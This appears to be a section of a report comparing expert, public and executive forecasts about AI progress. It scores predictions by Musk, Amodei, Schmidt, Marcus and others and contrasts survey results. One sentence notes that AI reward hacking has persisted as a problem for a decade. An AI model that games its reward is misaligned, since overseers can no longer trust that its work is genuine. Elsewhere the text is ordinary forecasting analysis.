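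After the AAAI survey, Russell told *New Scientist* that the benefits of conventional scaling had plateaued about a year earlier. Epoch AI's index of capabilities started rising faster at almost exactly that time. Both can be true, because much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. But anyone who predicted from this plateau that AI progress would slow was wrong.

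### Continual learning

The most frequently mentioned item is *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so it can't get better at a job the way a new employee does. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists continual learning among the weaknesses in the AAAI report, together with long-term planning, memory for past events and causal reasoning. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, Hassabis names both continual learning and world models. His colleague Oriol Vinyals said in 2026 that models still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

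An expert can name an ability that AI still lacks and also think AGI could arrive soon. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored models on ten broad abilities based on research into human intelligence. GPT-5 got a little under 60 out of 100 overall, but *Continual Learning* emphasises that it got zero for storing long-term memories. A zero in one area may matter more than the total suggests, because an assistant that forgets every correction will repeat its mistakes however clever it is.

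Developers have responded with tools that let a model write notes to itself, search old conversations, or carry its reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that limited memory had been an obstacle and that ordinary software could remove it within a single game. Short games can't show whether notes can also replace years of experience in a job.

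In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, Bouchard (2025) makes the broadest claim of no progress. She says language models have made none on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation or reliability. Hassabis and Karpathy describe similar weaknesses, but "no progress" is too strong. The length of the longest task that AI completes with 80% reliability roughly doubled in the spring of 2026, and models got much better at unfamiliar games. Her strongest case is data efficiency, because people still learn most things from far fewer examples than models do.

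### How far to trust agreement

Experts who say that AI is missing something usually combine an observation with a theory. They observe that models forget, invent facts, or fail on a task they managed an hour earlier, and theorize that only a new architecture, a body or symbolic reasoning will fix this.

Experts have identified AI's failures fairly reliably, but their theories about what is missing have a weaker record. Reward hacking and unreliability have both remained problems for ten years. However, larger models, reinforcement learning and added tools have reduced several failures that experts thought would need something new. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had ranked cognitive science above the neural networks and large datasets that later brought most of the progress.

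Experts have also been poor at predicting which problems would be solved first. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry decades before it mastered contest mathematics. A large majority doesn't make such forecasts much more reliable, because people who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. So the 76% in AAAI's survey is good evidence that researchers saw serious weaknesses in the systems of early 2025, but weak evidence about how long those weaknesses will last or what will remove them.

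Better records would help, and a majority of those who answered the perception questions in the AAAI survey wanted a public repository of predictions about AI, with regular checks. *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives the total as 59%, although the 40% who agreed and the 29% who strongly agreed add up to 69%. LEAP already includes something similar. Its panel predicts which weaknesses will still seem serious at the end of 2030, and researchers can compare those predictions with what the panel says then.

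## Public claims and public expectations compared with expert assessments

Most people hear about the future of AI from company leaders, well-known critics and the news rather than from forecasting surveys, and many have learned to dismiss the boldest predictions as hype. Hype can mean that a prediction went further than what later happened, or further than what informed people believed when the speaker made it. Readers can check the first once the prediction's deadline passes, but checking the second requires a record of what experts thought at the time.

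Comparing a public claim with expert forecasts can give the opposite result from comparing it with what later happened. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. Researchers who had answered the AI Impacts survey seven months earlier expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. His prediction was wildly exaggerated by their standard, but it turned out to be nearly right.

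If a company had promised in 2016 that by 2022 it would sell a robot that folds laundry as well as a shop employee, it would have agreed with the researchers surveyed that year and still been wrong.

The second test also depends on how accurate the experts are. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. But the same panel's median forecast for FrontierMath was more than four years too slow. Where experts have underestimated progress, a claim that goes beyond their forecasts isn't necessarily an exaggeration.

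### Ten claims and what happened

Scoring a prediction fairly requires the speaker's own words, the latest deadline those words allow and, after a miss, how late the event was. The same rule has to apply to enthusiasts and sceptics. Most of the predictions below are worded as in jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection of public predictions. The outcomes are as of early December 2026.

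| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | About a year so far |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI "o-series" model solves a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed | About eight months, by a later OpenAI model |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Missed, or too vague to score | Unknown |
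| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed | Perhaps three to nine months |
| Eric Schmidt, July 2025 | "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | July 2026 | Disputed | None to four months |
| Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | Models will "autonomously work for full days (8 working hours) by mid-2026" | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, missed at 80% | Unknown |
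| Gary Marcus, 2025 | "No single system will solve more than 4" of ten set tasks in 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct | |
| Gary Marcus, on Schmidt's forecast | "pure fantasy" | July 2026, borrowed from Schmidt | Disputed | |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Domestic robots will be "all demo and very little product" in 2026 | End of 2026 | Open, probably correct | |
| Gary Marcus, undated | Language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns" | None | Impossible to score | |

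Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made his prediction while answering a question about jobs. He adds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months, and that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design is secure.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used the reading most favorable to him, code at Anthropic itself, and still judged the prediction false. About seven months after he made it, AI was writing roughly half of the lines that staff merged into the company's shared code. With throwaway scripts included, the share was probably closer to 90%. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied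 to many teams but not all.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected Anthropic to reach 90% some 9 to 15 months after the prediction. It interpreted Amodei's words as giving about a 65% chance of this happening within six months. That forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.65², or 0.42, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, so it was poor but not absurd. Redwood also guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive at 90%, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. The prediction could therefore come true without most programming work disappearing.

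Musk has given several versions of his claim. Inquirer's *Elon Musk* (2024) quotes the March 2024 post in the table. A month later, he told the head of Norway's wealth fund that his guess was "around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk* (2024) quotes him as saying "next year, within two years" in the same interview, which would move the deadline to April 2026. In 2025 he predicted a system "smarter than any human at anything" that year or, failing that, "next year for sure". Taken literally, "for sure" means a probability of 100%, and a wrong forecast made at 100% receives an infinite penalty under logarithmic scoring.

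None of these versions includes a test. Whether AI is smarter than any single human depends on whether "smarter" means better at some things or at everything. By late 2026 AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the best agents still gave unreliable answers to questions about ordinary spreadsheets.

Altman's claim comes from his essay *Reflections*. Because he wrote "may", no outcome could strictly prove him wrong. He added that the agents might materially change what companies produce, but did not say how to measure that change. He has been more direct about his expectations of job losses, saying at a 2026 conference in Sydney that he had expected far more jobs to vanish by now and was "delighted to be wrong" (Small, *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a 'Jobs Apocalypse'*).

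Schmidt's claim is hard to judge because there is no agreed test for a world-class mathematician. Notes on the podcast, *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), date the episode to July 17, 2025, and give a forecast of one to two years for both AI mathematicians and AI programmers. If we hold him to one year, the deadline was July 17, 2026. OpenAI announced its result on the unit distance conjecture in May, before the deadline. Two days after the deadline, Levent Alpöge announced that AI had resolved a problem open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. By the one-year deadline, Schmidt was on time if the unit distance result is enough, but four months late if only the Riemann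 hypothesis is.

A stricter judge might accept none of them. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, written after the May result, accepted that AI was producing results at the level of PhD researchers but called it "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The later proofs weaken that judgement but don't refute it, because mathematicians also choose problems and explain results to others. Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann hypothesis.

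### The sceptics under the same rule

If Schmidt's prediction came true only a few weeks or months after his deadline, then Marcus, whom Todd quotes calling it "pure fantasy", was technically right but wrong to dismiss it so strongly. Scoring based only on the deadline would count this in Marcus's favor, but if the score also took into account how short the delay was, this would be one of his worst calls.

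His comments since then have been more careful. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed its procedure or failure rate. He thought the system could be a real step towards AGI or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic training data, with no value outside mathematics. Experiments can distinguish between these possibilities.

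His correct prediction was a safe one, because it would have failed only if, during 2025, one system had solved at least five of the ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. jessicata thought AI could perhaps manage the reading task, and a commenter added the task of writing a 10,000-line program, bringing the total to only two.

The remark about diminishing returns, from an interview by Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'*, sounds like a prediction that progress will slow, whereas Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen faster since April 2024. The remark could also mean that each extra dollar buys less progress than the one before. Progress could then stay fast as long as companies spend enough, so the remark is compatible with almost any outcome.

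Some critics judged the predictions before the deadline. In spring 2026, the mathematician Kolda wrote in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* of the "exaggerated predictions" of what Schmidt calls the San Francisco consensus, the view that AI will soon match the best mathematicians and programmers. She had reasonable evidence, because AI had just done poorly on a set of unpublished research problems. But Schmidt's one-year deadline was still months away, and most of the important results came after she wrote.

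### One in five, or only a little late

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's public scoreboard, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled 5 of the 11 predictions it follows. It marked only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It marked predictions by Amodei, Musk and Altman wrong, along with Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists. Todd's assessment the following month was much more favorable. He judged that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who took their six-month claims to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

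Both verdicts could be true of the same events. Suppose leaders make five claims, each with a six-month deadline, and the events happen after 6, 8, 10, 14 and 18 months. A strict grader would count only the first claim as correct, because the other four events happened late. But all five fall within Todd's range, and on average they are about five months late.

The choice of claims explains the rest, because the ledger tracks "the loudest public predictions" and so leaves out most cautious forecasts. Todd's rule is for claims about the next six months, and nobody knows whether it also works for longer ones. Musk made his March 2024 claim about 21 months before its deadline, so allowing three times as long would give him until mid-2029. A claim that came true that late would have been little use for predicting 2025.

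The ledger's one hit, credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also less impressive than it looks. In a bet with Paul Christiano about the gold medal, Yudkowsky put the chance somewhere above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. Yudkowsky came closer, but he hadn't said a gold medal was likely. At 16%, his log penalty would be 1.83, worse than the 0.69 for answering 50%.

Excluding Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company, the ledger has three predictions by company leaders, and all three were wrong. Three misses don't show that the leaders forecast badly. When Musk says "probably", he may mean a chance not much above 50%, and three independent predictions that each have a 50% chance of coming true will all fail one time in eight.

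jessicata graded eleven predictions about 2025. Nine were wrong, and in eight of those the forecaster had expected too much of AI. One person expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year, when the best score was 37.2%. Another expected an openly available model as good as OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter, and DeepSeek released one in the fourth.

These errors are the opposite of those made by the forecasting panels, which mostly expected too little progress. This is probably because panels ask all their members the same question, including those with nothing exciting to report, while public predictions come from people who volunteer them. As jessicata points out, people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress.

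Graders can also disagree about a single claim. The ledger calls Amodei's prediction about code a miss. jessicata calls it false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of how much work AI has done, but a commenter replied that Amodei might well have meant lines. Daring Fireball saved the prediction for a year, expecting it to look laughable, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" and that his main fault was being too facile.

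### A publication that grades itself

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit.

Partial credit gives the grader a lot of discretion. Of the ten 2025 predictions, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full. The staff who made the predictions also grade them, though they publish a reason for each verdict and don't edit the original wording.

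A success rate near half may be better than it sounds, because most of these predictions were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would often be right but would tell readers nothing useful. Judging the success rate fairly would require knowing how likely each event was beforehand, and the publication doesn't include those probabilities.

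The results by subject are more useful. With half credit, predictions about what companies would build and sell scored 75%, research scored 63% and hardware 44%. Investment and geopolitics each scored 38%, but on only four predictions each. The staff found they were wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The prediction was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

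### What each side gains

Company leaders have several reasons to give early dates. A company that seems close to a historic breakthrough can raise money and attract researchers more easily. Early dates also strengthen its requests to governments. On the podcast where he predicted AI mathematicians, Schmidt also said the country needed another 92 gigawatts of electricity for AI. Amodei argued for limits on chip exports to China at the same event where he made his forecast about code.

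In 2026 more than 150 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which warns governments about the AI industry's "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what its products can do. Futurism's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to "Believe the Hype" About AI* reports that the signatories want policymakers to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

Companies can also have an incentive to play down AI's effect on jobs. Small notes that Altman's more relaxed view of jobs came as OpenAI prepared a share sale that could value it at $1 trillion. Investors may like fast progress, but a company that predicts mass unemployment invites regulation. Altman says he changed his mind after letting AI answer his messages and realising how much he valued contact with real people, and both explanations could be true.

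False claims can also harm the company that makes them. Anthropic wants governments to believe its warnings about dangerous AI, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, must therefore admit when his predictions fail. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei called his prediction "absolutely true" than that the prediction was wrong. It also worried that criticism would discourage leaders from making checkable predictions, leaving the public with only vague ones.

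Critics have incentives too. A writer known for doubting AI has readers who expect more doubt, and may lose some of them by conceding a point. Marcus writes a newsletter and has written a book about the industry's failings. Many mathematicians fear for their jobs, which could lead them to underrate AI or, if they want help, to exaggerate the threat.

A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but doesn't show that it is false. Schmidt had spent decades in the technology industry, and his forecast about mathematics was far more accurate than those of researchers with no commercial interest.

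### How a claim changes in the news

News reports often drop the qualifications from experts' claims. Amodei said AI "may" be writing nearly all code within a year. A Business Insider report from that week, quoted by Daring Fireball, said AI "could be writing all of the code in our software in a year". This wording keeps some of the doubt but omits the qualification that programmers would still make the design decisions. When Amodei later told Benioff that his 90% prediction was true, several articles repeated the claim without the correction that followed moments later.

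A reporter can also choose between different statements by the same person. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything "by 2026 or 2027". Two months later, he was 70 or 80% confident that AI would reach a similar level of ability in two years, three years or "maybe four". The first statement sounds like a firm date, while the second allows until 2029 and leaves at least a one-in-five chance that he is wrong.

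Reports of expert forecasts can also be wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported that LEAP's experts gave the technology leaders' timeline only a 23% chance. The figure was actually the average expert's estimate of the share of panellists who would choose the rapid scenario. The confusion began in the Forecasting Research Institute's own publication. The experts also hadn't been judging Amodei's timeline, because the scenario was set in 2030 and he had named 2026 or 2027.

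These single cases don't show how common exaggeration is. To measure that, researchers have to compare many articles with their sources, as Petroc Sumner and colleagues did for health research in 2014. They checked 462 press releases from British universities against the original papers and the resulting news stories. When a press release overstated cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Much of the exaggeration therefore began before journalists were involved.

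Scott Brennen and colleagues at the University of Oxford examined 760 British news articles about AI from 2018. Nearly 60% focused on companies' products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. These figures don't measure how many of the claims in the articles were exaggerated.

### Three ways the public differs from experts

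Public expectations about AI involve at least three separate questions: how fast AI will improve, how much it will change the economy, and whether its effects will be good. People often treat these as one question when they say that the public overestimates or underestimates AI.

The public expects slower progress than experts or superforecasters do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the public's median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings beyond the May 2026 record of just over three hours. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. For the public's date to be right, each doubling would have to take about eight years.

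The question may be hard to resolve even if a model completes eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. Such a model would probably have a 50% horizon of more than 30 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

The public also expects AI to matter less overall than experts do. On a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8, the public's average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.18 to 7.25 in nine months, while the experts' average reached 8.06.

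The economic question is separate, because people can agree about AI and disagree about what it will do to jobs or growth. Take three invented forecasters who all expect growth of 2% a year if AI improves slowly:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Bram | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Chloe | 40% | 3% | 2.4% |

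Bram and Chloe forecast the same economic growth for different reasons. Bram doubts that AI will improve quickly, while Chloe doubts that rapid improvement would do much for the economy. In a survey that covers only growth, they would appear to agree. News of an AI breakthrough should change Bram's forecast a lot and Chloe's very little.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. The results, published in April 2025, show that 64% of the adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the experts. Together with LEAP's results, this suggests that the public expects slower technical progress than experts do but more damage to employment. The two surveys questioned different people, but someone could consistently hold both views if they thought AI needed little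 further improvement to replace workers.

The third gap is over whether AI's effects will be good. Pew found that 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same period and found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect.

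The experts' answers hardly differ between the two surveys, but the public's differ by 25 percentage points. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the difference in samples probably matters more. Pew recruits its panel at random from the whole country. Most of LEAP's public panel had already taken part in the institute's longer studies, so they had chosen to spend time on such questions. LEAP's panel is therefore a poor guide to how Americans in general feel about AI, though still useful for comparing forecasts of the same event. The surveys' answer options may also have differed.

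Opinion also varies widely between countries. In a 2024 Ipsos poll cited in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, 55% of people across the surveyed countries said AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. The share was 83% in China and 39% in the United States.

In answers to LEAP's more specific questions, experts were more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on problem solving and decision making, but not about its effect on relationships. About 73% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. For making difficult decisions, the figures were 58% and 37%, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Similar shares of experts (68%) and the public (67%) expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 51% of superforecasters.
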